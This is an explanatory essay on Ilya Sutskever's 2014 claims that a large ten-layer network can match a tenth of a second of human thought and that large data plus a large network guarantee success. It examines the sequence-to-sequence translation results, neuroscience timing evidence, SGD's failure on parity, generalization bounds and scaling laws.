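# Sutskever's 2014 deep learning hypothesis: what a big network and a big dataset can do

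## What Sutskever said in 2014, and the translation system behind it

The deep learning hypothesis is that a large artificial neural network with ten layers can do anything a person can do in a fraction of a second. Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google, stated it in a talk at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, since renamed NeurIPS) in Montreal in December 2014. He ended the talk with a second claim, that a very big dataset and a very big neural network guarantee success. Both claims went well beyond the translation system he was presenting.

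Sutskever had studied at Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton and, with Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky, built the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs. The three founded a company, DNNResearch, which Google then bought, according to insideHPC's *Data Science 101* (2015).

### Layers, parameters and training

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. The units are arranged in layers. All the units in a layer work at the same time, and the next layer starts from their results, so each layer is one round of parallel computation. Depth is the number of rounds carried out in sequence. A "deep" model is simply one that computes a function in multiple steps instead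 of one or two, as John Platt explained in *Machine Learning Trends from NIPS 2014*.

The weights are the network's parameters, and training sets their values. In supervised learning, engineers give the network inputs paired with the correct outputs (such as photographs with the names of the objects in them), measure how far off its answers are, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation calculates that direction for each parameter. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, repeats the adjustment on one small batch of examples after another.

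### The two claims

Sutskever had twenty minutes to speak on 9 December 2014, according to the programme for NeurIPS's *Oral Session 4*. Microsoft lists a recording of the talk, and Sutskever showed the old slides again in a talk in December 2024. Guerzhoy (2016) gives a close written version of both claims in *Overview*, a set of lecture slides for a Toronto course that he credited to Sutskever. In that version, the "fraction of a second" is 0.1 seconds, and the figure accompanies an argument based on how slow nerve cells are. The guarantee holds only if the network, the set of labelled examples and the budget for GPUs (the graphics processors on which researchers train networks) are all big enough, and it applies only to supervised learning. Learning from unlabelled data "is still very hard", according to the same slide.

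The ten-layer claim is about what a network could compute with the right parameters, while the success claim is about finding those parameters. A person might accept the first and doubt the second. The Toronto slides illustrate the same distinction with two examples. Python programs can compute a great deal, but at the time it seemed that no learning algorithm could turn examples into Python code. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, is easy to fit to data but too weak for hard problems. Deep networks were supposed to be both powerful and learnable.

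Sutskever had been making the first claim for more than a year. In Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions*, Ben Lorica reported on two public talks he had heard within a week, one by Sutskever and one by Jeff Dean, also of Google. Both speakers were confident that large ten-layer networks, given enough training data, could equal humans at any perception task that takes 0.1 second. Lorica's post is undated, but on his University of Toronto page Sutskever dates his talk to 2013 and recommends Lorica's summary of it. Meetup (2013) announced a public talk by Dean in Palo Alto on 16 October 2013. Lorica probably attended that talk, which would date his post to the same month.

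The 2013 version was narrower than the one in Montreal. It covered perception, such as recognising a spoken word or an object in a picture, and the Meetup announcement gave the title of Sutskever's talk as "Neural Networks for Machine Perception". Lorica reported that both men admitted the excitement rested on empirical results. Eight to ten layers worked well in practice, he wrote, but there was little theory to explain why that should be the best number.

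By December 2014 Dean had dropped the restriction to perception too. The day before Sutskever's talk, coderush (2014) posted Dean's slides on the programmers' forum Hacker News under the title *Large Scale Deep Learning*. One reader pointed to page 26, where Dean had written that "the right big 10-layer network" can do anything humans can do in 0.1 seconds. The reader called this "a very bold claim" but thought it likely to be true. Two days later Dean was in Montreal to give a talk advertised in McGill University's *Scaling Deep Learning* (2014). So at least two prominent people at Google were presenting the hypothesis to audiences that week.

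### The version in print

*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014), the paper Sutskever was presenting, also makes both claims, in more sober terms. In the introduction, the three wrote that deep networks are powerful because they can perform arbitrary parallel computation for a modest number of steps. As an example, they cited a mathematical result that a network with only two layers between input and output can sort N numbers of N bits each, if the size of those layers grows with the square of N.

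They then said that if some setting of the network's parameters gives good results, and the labelled training set holds enough information to specify the parameters, "supervised backpropagation will find these parameters and solve the problem". They mentioned in parentheses one reason to think a good setting exists, which is that humans can solve the task very rapidly.

This passage joins the two claims into one argument. Human speed is evidence that good parameters exist, and their existence, together with enough data, allows training to succeed. The closing slide in Montreal left out the condition that good parameters exist and presented size alone as a guarantee of success. The printed sentence is still a strong claim, because "will find" leaves no room for training to fail, and the paper gives neither a proof nor a citation for it.

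### How the system translated

Ordinary deep networks take inputs and return outputs of fixed size. Sentences vary in length, and a French translation usually differs in length from its English original. A recurrent network handles varying lengths by applying the same parameters to each item of a sequence in turn, while carrying forward a state, which is a set of numbers that depends on all the items so far. Plain recurrent networks are hard to train when a relevant word lies many steps back. Long short-term memory (LSTM), a design from 1997, handles such gaps better because its units can hold a value over many steps.

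Sutskever and colleagues used two LSTMs. The first takes in the English sentence word by word, with each word converted into a list of 1,000 numbers. At the end of the sentence its state consists of 8,000 numbers: four layers of 1,000 cells, with two numbers in each cell. The count is the same for a sentence of five words or fifty, and those 8,000 numbers are all that the second LSTM receives of the English. Starting from them, the second LSTM computes a probability for every word in its French vocabulary. The program chooses a word and feeds it back in, the LSTM computes probabilities for the next one, and this continues until the program chooses a marker for the end of the sentence. In symbols:

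$$p(y_1,\ldots,y_{T'} \mid x_1,\ldots,x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T'} p(y_t \mid v, y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})$$

Here x₁ to x_T are the English words, y₁ to y_T′ are the French words, and v is the list of 8,000 numbers. The lengths T and T′ may differ. The right-hand side is the probability of the first French word given v, times the probability of the second given v and the first, and so on to the last. A model that produces a sequence by predicting each item from those before it is called autoregressive.

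Training adjusted the parameters to raise the average log probability of the correct French sentence given the English one. There are far too many possible French sentences to try them all and find the most probable translation, so the program used beam search. It extended a small number of partial translations by every possible next word, kept the most probable ones and repeated.

The system was large for its day. Each network had 384 million parameters, and the training set held 12 million sentence pairs, with 304 million English words and 348 million French. Training took about ten days on a machine with eight GPUs. Only 64 million of the parameters were in the recurrent connections of the two LSTMs. The other 320 million were used to represent individual words. The model needed 1,000 numbers for each of its 160,000 English words and 2,000 for each of its 80,000 French words, which served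 as both input and output.

### What the results showed

The team measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine translation matches human reference translations. They mainly compared their system with a phrase-based system, the established kind of statistical translator, which builds a translation from short phrases found in existing translations.

| System | BLEU, English to French |
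|---|---|
| One LSTM system, English in normal order | 26.17 |
| One LSTM system, English reversed | 30.59 |
| Two reversed systems combined | 33.27 |
| Five reversed systems combined | 34.81 |
| Phrase-based baseline | 33.30 |
| Baseline's candidates rescored by five reversed systems | 36.5 |
| Best competing system | 37.0 |

A single network scored almost three points below the phrase-based baseline. An ensemble of five networks, trained from different random starting values and used together, scored a point and a half above the baseline, but the best competing system was more than two points higher still. The ensemble lost points whenever the reference translation contained a word outside its vocabulary, because the team had replaced all such words with one placeholder. The team came closest to the best system's score by using the ensemble to help choose among 1,000 candidate translations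 that the baseline had produced for each sentence.

The largest single gain in the paper came from reversing the order of the English words while leaving the French alone, which raised a single network's BLEU score from 25.9 to 30.6 (the results table has 26.17 for the lower figure). Reversal puts the first English words close to the first French ones, and the team thought these short links gave training an easier start, though they had no complete explanation. They had also failed to train a plain recurrent network on the sentences in normal order. These results fit awkwardly with the success claim, because a person had to find the word order that made the problem easier to learn. The data held the same information in both orders and the network had the same number of parameters, yet the team reported that SGD found a much better solution when the English was reversed.

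The system could not test the ten-layer claim. It had four layers, but the number of computing rounds depended on the sentence. Each French word has to come out before work on the next can begin, so translating 25 words into 25 takes well over a hundred rounds in sequence. People also take longer than a fraction of a second to translate a sentence. Sutskever and his coauthors found that each added layer cut perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next word, by nearly 10%. But each layer also enlarged the state, which they suspected was the reason for the improvement. The system was an impressive illustration of what large networks could learn, but on a task outside the hypothesis.

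### Reception

In the reviews on NeurIPS's page for *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, one reviewer doubted that the idea could be a practical solution to machine translation, and another called the model elegant but wrote that the "experimental results are not convincing". The authors replied that they had mistakenly trained on less than 25% of the available data. After they corrected the mistake, doubled the vocabulary and cut the training batches to an eighth of their former size, the score for direct translation rose from 16.2 BLEU to 30.77. The success claim would predict such a jump from more data and a bigger network, but because three things had changed at once, nobody can say how much of it came from the extra data.

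The network's translations could be fluent but badly wrong. In *Machine Translation with RNN*, Guerzhoy (2017) showed students an example, also from Sutskever's slides. The French sentence was about letting pilots order passengers to shut off their devices during instrument landings. In the network's English translation, the pilots "ask passengers to stop their aircraft from landing in instruments".

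Paul Mineiro, a machine learning researcher who wrote up the meeting, called Sutskever's presentation the talk of the conference but did not endorse its claims. Platt, a senior scientist at Microsoft Research, gave a calmer account. He reported that the system translated almost as well as the state of the art and was more general, because it could map any input sequence to an output sequence. He did not discuss the two big claims. He also pointed to another paper from the conference, in which Ba and Caruana trained a shallow network to copy the outputs of a deep one. The shallow network could learn the function this way, but not directly from the data. Platt took this as a sign that depth might be a trick for making learning easier. If he was right, then for at least some tasks, depth matters more for finding good parameters than for what the trained network can compute.

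## Why a ten-layer network should match a tenth of a second of human thought

Platt's suspicion was about training. Sutskever had a separate reason for wanting depth, which came from the speed of nerve cells. Sutskever, in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, a guest post from January 2015, spelled out the reasoning behind the slide he had shown a month earlier. It has two premises and a conclusion:

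1. A human neuron fires no more than about 100 times a second, so in 0.1 seconds it can fire only about ten times. Whatever the brain does in that time, it does in about ten steps, with a huge number of neurons working in parallel at each step.
2. An artificial neuron can do the job of a real one, or near enough.
3. Therefore, if a person can do a task in 0.1 seconds, some setting of the weights lets a large ten-layer network do it too.

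A ten-layer network could match a tenth of a second of thought by copying a person's brain. Each layer would have one artificial unit for every neuron, and the weights between layers would be the strengths of the brain's own connections. The first layer would represent the neurons' activity in the first hundredth of a second, the second layer their activity in the next hundredth, and so on. If the units behave like neurons, the tenth layer ends up in the state that the brain reaches after 0.1 seconds, which includes the answer. The copy can also handle the brain's many loops, in which later areas send signals back to earlier ones, because a neuron that is active at the third step and again at the seventh is represented in both layers. Sutskever gave a shorter version of this argument in December 2024, when he told his audience to take the person's connections and embed them in the artificial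 network. A Chinese blog post, *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, has a transcript of that talk.

The argument shows only that good weights exist. It gives no way to find them, and nobody can copy them from a living brain because nobody can read out its connection strengths. Sutskever acknowledged this when he wrote that a large network could solve the task "if only its connections are set to the appropriate values".

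The argument is about whether a network can do a task at all, so one human example is enough. Sutskever considered it highly convincing evidence that a large network could do a complex task if even one person in the world had an uncanny skill at it and could perform it in a fraction of a second. The standard is therefore the best expert alive rather than the average person, which makes the hypothesis bolder than it first sounds.

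Sutskever argued that the network need not be impossibly large, because the brain performs the same tasks without being exponentially large. A network with a single layer between input and output can represent any function if it has one unit for every possible input, but even a black-and-white picture of 30 by 30 dots has 2⁹⁰⁰ possible versions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The brain is much smaller than that. In *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (1986), the computer scientist Jerome Feldman estimated that it has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10⁴ connections each, or 10¹⁵ connections in total. That is about 2.6 million times the number of parameters in one of the 2014 translation networks, and a ten-layer network would need ten times more if every layer stored its own copy of the connections. These figures are an upper limit, and Sutskever expected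 the real requirement to be far smaller.

One of his reasons was that real neurons may be noisy, so that it takes many of them to do the work of one artificial unit, which just passes on a number. In *Ultra-Sparse Representations in Neural Networks*, Simon Thorpe, a neuroscientist in Toulouse, gives a figure for neurons that fire at random around an average rate. The brain would need 281 of them to signal a rate of 100 firings a second to within 10% in a window of 10 milliseconds.

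### Where the number ten came from

The firing count is only half of the explanation. Ten layers was also about as deep as researchers could train.

In *Ilya Sutskever*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast recorded before the pandemic, Sutskever dated the idea to 2010 or 2011. In 2010 his collaborator James Martens had invented the Hessian-free optimiser, a training method that takes account of how the error curves as well as how steeply it falls. Martens used it to train a ten-layer network from scratch, when most people trained deep networks one layer at a time. Sutskever connected this with the ten neuron firings that fit into 100 ms and concluded that a big network with lots of labelled data had to succeed.

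In 2024 Sutskever said his team had talked about ten layers because those were the networks they knew how to train, and about a fraction of a second because ten layers corresponded to that much brain time. With more layers, he said, you could do more. So the time limit in the hypothesis came from the state of the technology in 2014, rather than from anything special that happens in the brain at 0.1 seconds.

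The number of layers in the best networks was already growing when Sutskever presented this argument. In the January 2015 essay, "large deep neural networks" had 10 to 20 layers, and the best networks for recognising objects had 20 to 25. In an August interview with Beyer (2015), *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, Sutskever said that 10 or 15 layers should basically solve vision, and that the best networks were getting deeper every year. He regarded this trend as a success for his vague, intuitive arguments. It also suggests that one layer does less than one round of firing in the brain, since the best networks used more than twice as many layers as the number of rounds that fit in a tenth of a second.

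### Feldman's hundred steps and Thorpe's ten stages

Sutskever told Beyer that the argument was old and that he had seen it in a paper from the early 1980s, probably one by Feldman and Dana Ballard. According to *Rapid visual categorization is not guided by early salience-based selection* (Tsotsos, Kotseruba and Wloka, 2019), Feldman and Ballard concluded that people can carry out complex behaviours in fewer than a hundred neural time steps. In *Computational Constraints from Biology*, Feldman (1984) called the number of sequential steps in intelligent activity "remarkably small". Two years later he wrote of a "100-step rule", reasoning that human reactions take a few hundred milliseconds, about 100 times as long as a neuron takes to switch. At 100 steps, a half-second reaction allows 5 ms per step.

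Feldman wanted to rule out the view, held by many cognitive scientists at the time, that the mind is a program running on a conventional computer, which works through a long list of instructions one by one. Such a program would take far too long on hardware as slow as neurons. Rumelhart, in *The Architecture of Mind*, drew the same lesson from neurons being about a million times slower than computer components. The brain has to compensate by using very many neurons at once. Sutskever turned this negative argument into a prediction that an artificial network with equally few steps will be good enough. His version relies much more on the neuron premise, because the artificial units have to do as much in each step as real neurons do.

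In discussing the 100-step argument, HKU Philosophy objects that the number of steps depends on what counts as one. Pressing "print" is one step for the user but many for the computer. This objection weakens the ten-layer claim more than it weakens Feldman's rule. Feldman's rule still excludes a serial program that needs millions of steps, even if each neural step is equivalent to a hundred instructions. But if each neural step took ten layers to reproduce, the network would need a hundred layers instead of ten.

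In 1989, Thorpe and Michel Imbert derived the number ten from the anatomy of the visual system instead. Thorpe and Gautrais restated the argument in *Rapid Visual Processing using Spike Asynchrony*. Neurons in the temporal lobe, at the far end of the visual pathway, respond selectively to faces only 80–100 ms after a picture appears. Information from the retina passes through roughly ten stages to reach them, which leaves about 10 ms for each stage. Signals travel slowly within the cortex, so each stage may have as little as 5 ms for computation. Most cortical neurons fire fewer than 100 times a second, so each has time for about one spike (a single firing) before the next stage must begin.

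Counting how many neurons can fire one after another in 0.1 seconds gives the hypothesis a better foundation than Sutskever's own count of how often one neuron can fire. Each layer in a network passes its results on once, and the interval between two spikes of the same neuron does not determine how quickly its neighbour can respond. Rumelhart's figure of a hundred steps per second allows ten steps in 0.1 seconds. Steps of 5 ms would allow twenty, and HKU Philosophy's top figure of a thousand changes of state per second would allow a hundred. The visual recordings favour the estimate of ten, because neurons in each successive area start responding about 10 ms later than those in the area before.

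In the best-known experiment on fast vision, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot flashed photographs for 20 ms at people who had never seen them (*Speed of processing in the human visual system*, 1996). The participants had to respond or hold back depending on whether the photograph contained an animal, and Tsotsos and colleagues report that they were right 94% of the time. Reaction times include the time it takes to move, so the team also recorded electrical activity in the brain. The recordings for the two kinds of trial began to differ about 150 ms after a photograph appeared, so by then the brain had processed the picture well enough to tell them apart.

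That is still 50% longer than the tenth of a second in the hypothesis. At 10 ms a stage, it allows 15 layers, and Tsotsos and colleagues used about 15 as their upper limit for a biologically plausible model of the task. Later experiments got closer to 100 ms by measuring eye movements, which are quicker than hand movements. When people see two pictures side by side, they can reliably look towards the one with an animal in 120–130 ms. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features through Spike Timing Dependent Plasticity* subtracts 20–30 ms for the eye muscles, which leaves 100 ms or less for vision. For faces, Thorpe gives a minimum of 100 ms, including the eye movement. These are people's fastest responses, though, and the task is only to choose between left and right.

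### Feedback in the visual system

With so little time available, Thorpe and others inferred that signals make essentially one pass through the visual system, from the eye upwards. Standard image-recognition networks work the same way. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* tested this inference by showing people pictures in rapid succession and comparing their brain responses with those to pictures shown for 500 ms each. The first wave of activity in the rapid series peaked at about 100 ms. That left little time for signals to travel back down from the top of the visual hierarchy, and the researchers could separate this wave from the feedback that came later. But they thought neurons within an area had enough time to exchange signals with each other.

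This mostly favors the ten-layer claim. The slow, long-range feedback happens largely after the first 0.1 seconds, and the copying argument can accommodate loops anyway. The local exchanges are more of a problem because each one adds a step that we would miss by counting only the areas a signal passes through. The true number of steps could therefore be higher than ten.

### Can an artificial neuron replace a real one?

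Sutskever assumed the neuron premise and never claimed to have established it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he described his attitude as "let's just assume it is and roll with it". In the 2015 essay he wrote that the ten-layer claim "is not scientific fact", since real neurons could be much more powerful than artificial ones. He added that they could also be much less powerful, and he thought the hypothesis plausible either way. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, treats the 2024 talk as an example of "incredibly simplistic and fanciful" theorising, on the grounds that he took an artificial neuron to be the computational equivalent of a biological one. In the talk, however, he introduced the idea as "dogma" and said only that the two kinds of neuron are not too different. He offered no evidence for it there, and there is now some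 evidence against it.

A cortical neuron receives thousands of inputs along dendrites, branching fibres that can produce their own electrical spikes before signals reach the cell body. In 2021 Beniaguev, Segev and London measured how much computation this adds by training artificial networks to reproduce, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed computer simulation of one large type of cortical neuron. Makarov, Pagkalos and Poirazi report in *Dendrites and Efficiency* (2023) that this took a network of five to eight layers. When Beniaguev's team removed the simulated neuron's NMDA receptors, which help dendrites produce those spikes, a network with a single hidden layer (one between input and output) was enough.

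If each of the ten steps needs five to eight layers, a network that copies 0.1 seconds of brain activity needs 50 to 80 layers instead of ten, and far more units. In 2003 Poirazi and Mel found that two layers could predict a neuron's output, which would turn ten steps into about 20 layers. But according to Makarov and colleagues, such earlier work tried to predict only the average firing rate and ignored the exact timing. Which figure is right depends on how much the brain relies on precise timing. Fifty to 80 is probably too high for most tasks, since a network can do a task without imitating everything the neurons do. Ten layers is hard to defend as a guarantee, but a limit of fewer than a hundred would still support the main idea that the necessary computation is short.

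The timing of spikes may matter more than the standard artificial neuron allows. That neuron outputs a number, which people usually interpret as a firing rate. Thorpe and Gautrais pointed out that a rate is very hard to read from a single spike. A neuron that fires 100 times a second on average has a roughly 35% chance of not firing at all in a given 10 ms. They proposed that the brain uses the order in which neurons fire, with the most strongly stimulated going first. Six neurons can fire in 720 orders, so even one spike each can carry a lot of information. In their simulation of the early visual system, one spike per neuron was enough to pick out the contours in an image. *Spiking Neurons have more Computational Power than Sigmoidal Neurons* also starts from the conflict between fast vision and firing rates, and reaches the conclusion stated in its title ("sigmoidal" neurons are a common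 artificial kind with a smooth response). Sutskever doubted that spikes were important. He said on the podcast that people who get spiking networks to work do it by making them simulate ordinary ones.

Practical results have supported the premise better than biology has. By Thorpe's figures, the network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton built in 2012 had 650,000 units, while the human visual system has about 4 billion neurons. Its successors reached what he called superhuman performance on ImageNet without dendrites, spikes, feedback connections, memory or attention. Thorpe, who would like to see spikes in artificial networks, accepted that one-way networks "really can be very powerful", though he questioned whether vision had been solved. At least for sorting photographs into categories, a network evidently does not need most of what a real neuron has.

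### How much people take in at a glance

The strength of the hypothesis depends on what people can do in 0.1 seconds. Experiments that limit viewing time do not support Sutskever's claim on the podcast that in 100 ms "you can perfectly recognize any object".

Mary Potter and her colleagues showed people rapid series of six or twelve colour photographs, each on screen for between 13 and 80 ms, and asked whether a particular scene, such as a smiling couple, had been among them. When the scene had been in a series of six and the question came afterwards, people detected it about 60% of the time at 13 ms and 73% at 80 ms, according to Tsotsos and colleagues. This was better than chance. In an earlier experiment of Potter's, people who knew what to look for found it more than 70% of the time after 125 ms of viewing. When she tested their memory for pictures they had not been told to look for,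 they needed about 300 ms to reach 50%.

The brain can keep working on a picture after it disappears, so a 20 ms flash can allow more than 20 ms of thought. Thorpe's participants saw no second picture to interrupt that work, whereas in Potter's series the next photograph appeared immediately. Thorpe's photographs were also easier because the animal was usually near the middle, where participants were already looking. When Tsotsos and colleagues repeated Thorpe's experiment with everything outside a small central circle blanked out, people still did well as long as roughly a third of the animal lay inside the circle.

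These limits make the hypothesis easier to defend but less interesting. If people cannot recognise an object in 0.1 seconds, the argument gives no reason to expect that a ten-layer network can. Sutskever's 2015 list of things humans do in a fraction of a second included understanding speech, but a single spoken word often lasts several tenths of a second, so understanding even one word is outside the strict version of the claim.

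### Tasks that take longer

By the same argument, ten layers may be too few for anything that requires thought. Sutskever told Beyer that although a network is highly parallel, its power comes from its sequential nature, and that "depth is the sequential part". As he explained in his 2015 essay, any algorithm can run on a circuit with one layer for each time step, so a deeper circuit can run longer algorithms. Some tasks need fewer layers than one would expect. Sutskever was so surprised by the theorem about sorting with two hidden layers that he trained a small network to sort ten 6-bit numbers, and it learned easily. But such a shortcut isn't guaranteed for every task. At one layer per 10 ms, a second of human thought corresponds to 100 layers, a minute to 6,000 and an hour to 360,000.

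A language model can perform more steps of computation without adding layers by writing intermediate text before it answers, which is called a chain of thought. Each new word goes back in as input, and the computation passes through all the layers again. A model with 50 layers that writes 200 words first can therefore perform up to 10,000 layers of computation in sequence. At the same rough rate of ten layers per tenth of a second, that is equivalent to 100 seconds of human thought.

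The extra steps are limited by what the network can pass on in writing. In a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, the processing of a new word can draw on intermediate results from earlier words, but these feed only into higher layers. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written word. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 80,000, the size of the French vocabulary in the 2014 translation system, conveys about 16 bits of information. Long division works well within this limit because each intermediate result is a few digits that the model can write down. A half-formed visual impression is much harder to put into words, so the number of layers still matters for that kind of work.

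Sutskever expected progress to come from longer computation well before chain of thought became common. In the 2015 interview he predicted that models that could perform more sequential steps would be more successful, and he compared the change to letting a parallel computer run for longer. His example was attention, a mechanism that lets a network focus on different parts of its input in turn. By 2024 he was calling what the brain does in a tenth of a second intuition, which deep learning had learned to reproduce, and distinguishing it from reasoning, which was only beginning to appear.

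## Why enough data and a big enough network should guarantee success

The speed of the brain is a reason to think that good weights exist, but someone still has to find them. In his January 2015 essay, written for the blog of the machine learning researcher Yisong Yue, Sutskever explained why he expected training to succeed. His reasoning has four steps:

1. For a task that people do quickly, some setting of a large network's weights does it well.
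2. SGD finds weights that do well on the training examples.
3. With enough examples, a network does about as well on new cases as it did in training.
4. So the trained network solves the problem, or comes close.

In the essay, Sutskever wrote that SGD "probably will" solve the problem if the network is large and deep, a more careful claim than the one on the closing slide in Montreal. By August he was telling Beyer that with a very large, deep network and a lot of data "you will almost necessarily succeed".

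### Can SGD find the weights?

SGD lowers the error step by step, like someone walking downhill. If the error were convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl, going downhill would always lead to the bottom. A neural network's error is not convex, so SGD could get stuck where the error is still high.

Finding the best weights is also NP-hard, and Sutskever noted that for some datasets this holds for a network with only three hidden units. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would give a fast method for thousands of other hard problems, such as working out the best timetable for a large school. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists think none exists.

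Training a neural network is NP-hard in general, and Sutskever had no theoretical explanation for why stochastic gradient descent (SGD) succeeds anyway. He wrote that SGD "just solves it in practice" and called this a "very fortunate fact" on which the success of deep learning depends. NP-hardness concerns the worst datasets anyone could construct, and photographs and sentences may be far easier. A useful network also doesn't have to be the best possible one. These two points make SGD's record consistent with the theory, but they don't give a reason to expect success on a new problem.

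Sutskever had come across a problem where SGD failed, which was computing the parity of a string of bits. The parity is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 if the number is even. He trained networks to compute it for 25 bits and for 29 bits, but never managed 31.

Parity is hard for SGD because flipping any bit flips the answer, so no single bit or weighted sum of bits correlates with the output. *The subset parity learning problem* describes a general version in which the answer depends on a secret subset of the bits, which the learner has to find. A guess that is wrong about just one bit gives the right answer exactly half the time, which is no better than chance, so the learner can't tell that it is close. With 31 bits there are about 2.1 billion possible subsets. Sutskever hypothesized, as he said many other scientists did, that networks first learn the most blatant correlations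 in the data and use them to reach more complicated ones, but parity has no easy correlations to start from.

This is a serious problem for the 2014 paper's claim that backpropagation "will find these parameters" if they exist and the data can specify them. Both conditions hold for parity, but SGD still fails. One hidden layer of 31 simple threshold units can compute the parity of 31 bits. A few dozen random examples usually contain enough information to identify the secret subset, and Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, finds it almost instantly.

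Sutskever said he was not calling parity over 30 bits impossible, and he wondered whether larger initial weights would have helped. Other researchers have since trained a network of a different design on strings of 250 bits. As with reversing the English sentences in the translation system, the improvement came from a person's decision about how to set up the problem, rather than from size or data alone.

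### How many examples are enough?

A network overfits when it does much better on its training examples than on new ones. Sutskever argued that enough data prevents this, using a result he credited to a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. A bad network can look good by luck if the training set is small. The chance of this shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, but it grows with the number of networks that training could choose from. The number of examples therefore has to grow with the logarithm of the number of possible networks.

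A computer stores each parameter as a 32-bit number, so a network with N parameters has 32N bits, and there are at most 2^(32N) such networks. The base-2 logarithm of that count is 32N, so Sutskever concluded that a network won't overfit much if it has more than 32N training examples. If only 4 bits of each parameter matter, about 4N examples would be enough.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, give a general form of this bound. If every possible network counts equally, it becomes:

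$$\text{error on new cases} - \text{training error} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{32N\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here m is the number of independent examples, errors are fractions between 0 and 1, and δ is the small probability that the bound fails. With exactly 32N examples, the right-hand side is about 0.59, so a network with 5% error in training could still have 64% error on new cases. Reducing the gap to 10 percentage points takes about 35 times as many examples, which is more than the "small constant factor" by which Sutskever said his number might be off.

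Even without it, the translation system was far below the threshold. Its 384 million parameters require about 12.3 billion examples, roughly 1,000 times the 12 million sentence pairs it had. At 4 bits per parameter, it would still have needed 128 times as many pairs as it had. Counting each of the 348 million French words as a separate example reduces the shortfall to a factor of 35, but this version of the bound requires independent examples, and words in the same sentence are not independent.

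The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network with too few examples to meet it can still do well. The translation network had too few but still translated sentences it had never seen, which the counting argument does not explain.

### Why large networks overfit less than expected

The translation system was one case of a general puzzle. As *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) describes it, classical theory suggests that networks with far more parameters than they need should do badly outside their training data, but in practice they often do well. According to *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), the standard bounds on such networks' error rates are often useless because they exceed 100%.

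One clue is double descent, in which a model's error on new cases can fall, rise and then fall again as the model gains parameters. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that researchers had seen this about three decades before it became a famous puzzle of deep learning, and that it also happens in linear models. The proposed explanation is that larger models can settle on simpler solutions. Bounds like Valiant's can account for this if they give simple solutions more weight instead of treating all solutions equally.

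*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) measured how simple the solutions are. A student network generates candidate passages for its own training, and a teacher network trained on real text picks which ones the student learns from. Anyone with the student's starting weights and a record of the teacher's choices can rebuild the trained student, so the length of that record is an upper limit on how much the student has learned. For language models with well-balanced parameters and data, the record came to about 1 bit per parameter. Among models that predicted text equally well, the larger ones needed shorter records.

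Such language models train on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. That is below Sutskever's 32N but well above 4N, and 20 times what would be needed if each parameter counted as 1 bit. His guess that most of the bits were noise was good and, if anything, too cautious.

The resulting guarantees are valid but loose. Tokens in a text depend on each other, so Finzi and colleagues derived a bound that does not need independent examples. It limits the model's loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In their worked example, the training loss is about 2, and the bound limits a compressed version of the model to a loss of about 3.8 on new text. Random guessing would give a loss of about 11. Theorists can now explain part of why large language models don't overfit, but only for predicting text similar to the training text.

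### Bengio's objection

The counting argument applies to any model that a fixed number of bits can describe, so it is not a reason to prefer deep networks. Yoshua Bengio, another leading deep learning researcher, made a related objection in the comments under the essay. He thought Sutskever's reasons would apply equally well to kernel machines, which judge a new input by its similarity to stored training examples.

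Bengio argued that deep networks also make useful assumptions about the world. One is that data results from many nearly independent factors. Photographs of people, for example, vary by gender, age, hair colour and whether the person wears glasses. A network that learns a separate detector for each factor can handle a combination it has never seen. Thirty yes-or-no factors produce more than a billion combinations, and a method that relies on overall similarity may need examples close to a large share of them. Depth adds the assumption that complicated factors are built out of simpler ones. Bengio stressed that these assumptions do not suit every function.

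Sutskever replied that he was using the word "generalization" differently. He meant only a small gap between training error and test error, so a terrible model generalizes well if it does equally badly on training and test data. A small gap is easy to get with enough examples. Getting a low training error is harder, and he thought deep networks managed it because they can perform computations such as sorting or multiplying numbers. Kernel machines and shallow networks of reasonable size can't do this.

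The two largely agreed in the end. Bengio accepted that Sutskever's term "powerful" included what Bengio meant by better assumptions. Sutskever agreed that independent hidden factors were part of the explanation, though he doubted they were all of it.

The guarantee is weaker because success depends on how well deep networks fit the problem, as well as on size and data. Sutskever called the fit between deep networks and the problems people care about "a very nontrivial fact about the universe". He offered two explanations, which he described as idle speculation. The first was that humans and animals could not solve these problems if no efficient program existed for them, and the second was that something about physics or evolution may produce problems of this kind. Parity shows that having an efficient program is not enough, since a program for parity takes one line of code.

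### Scaling laws

Researchers later replaced the question of whether a big network will succeed with a measurement of how much better it gets. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, for how a model's loss falls as parameters, data or computation grow. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

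$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by having a limited number of training tokens.

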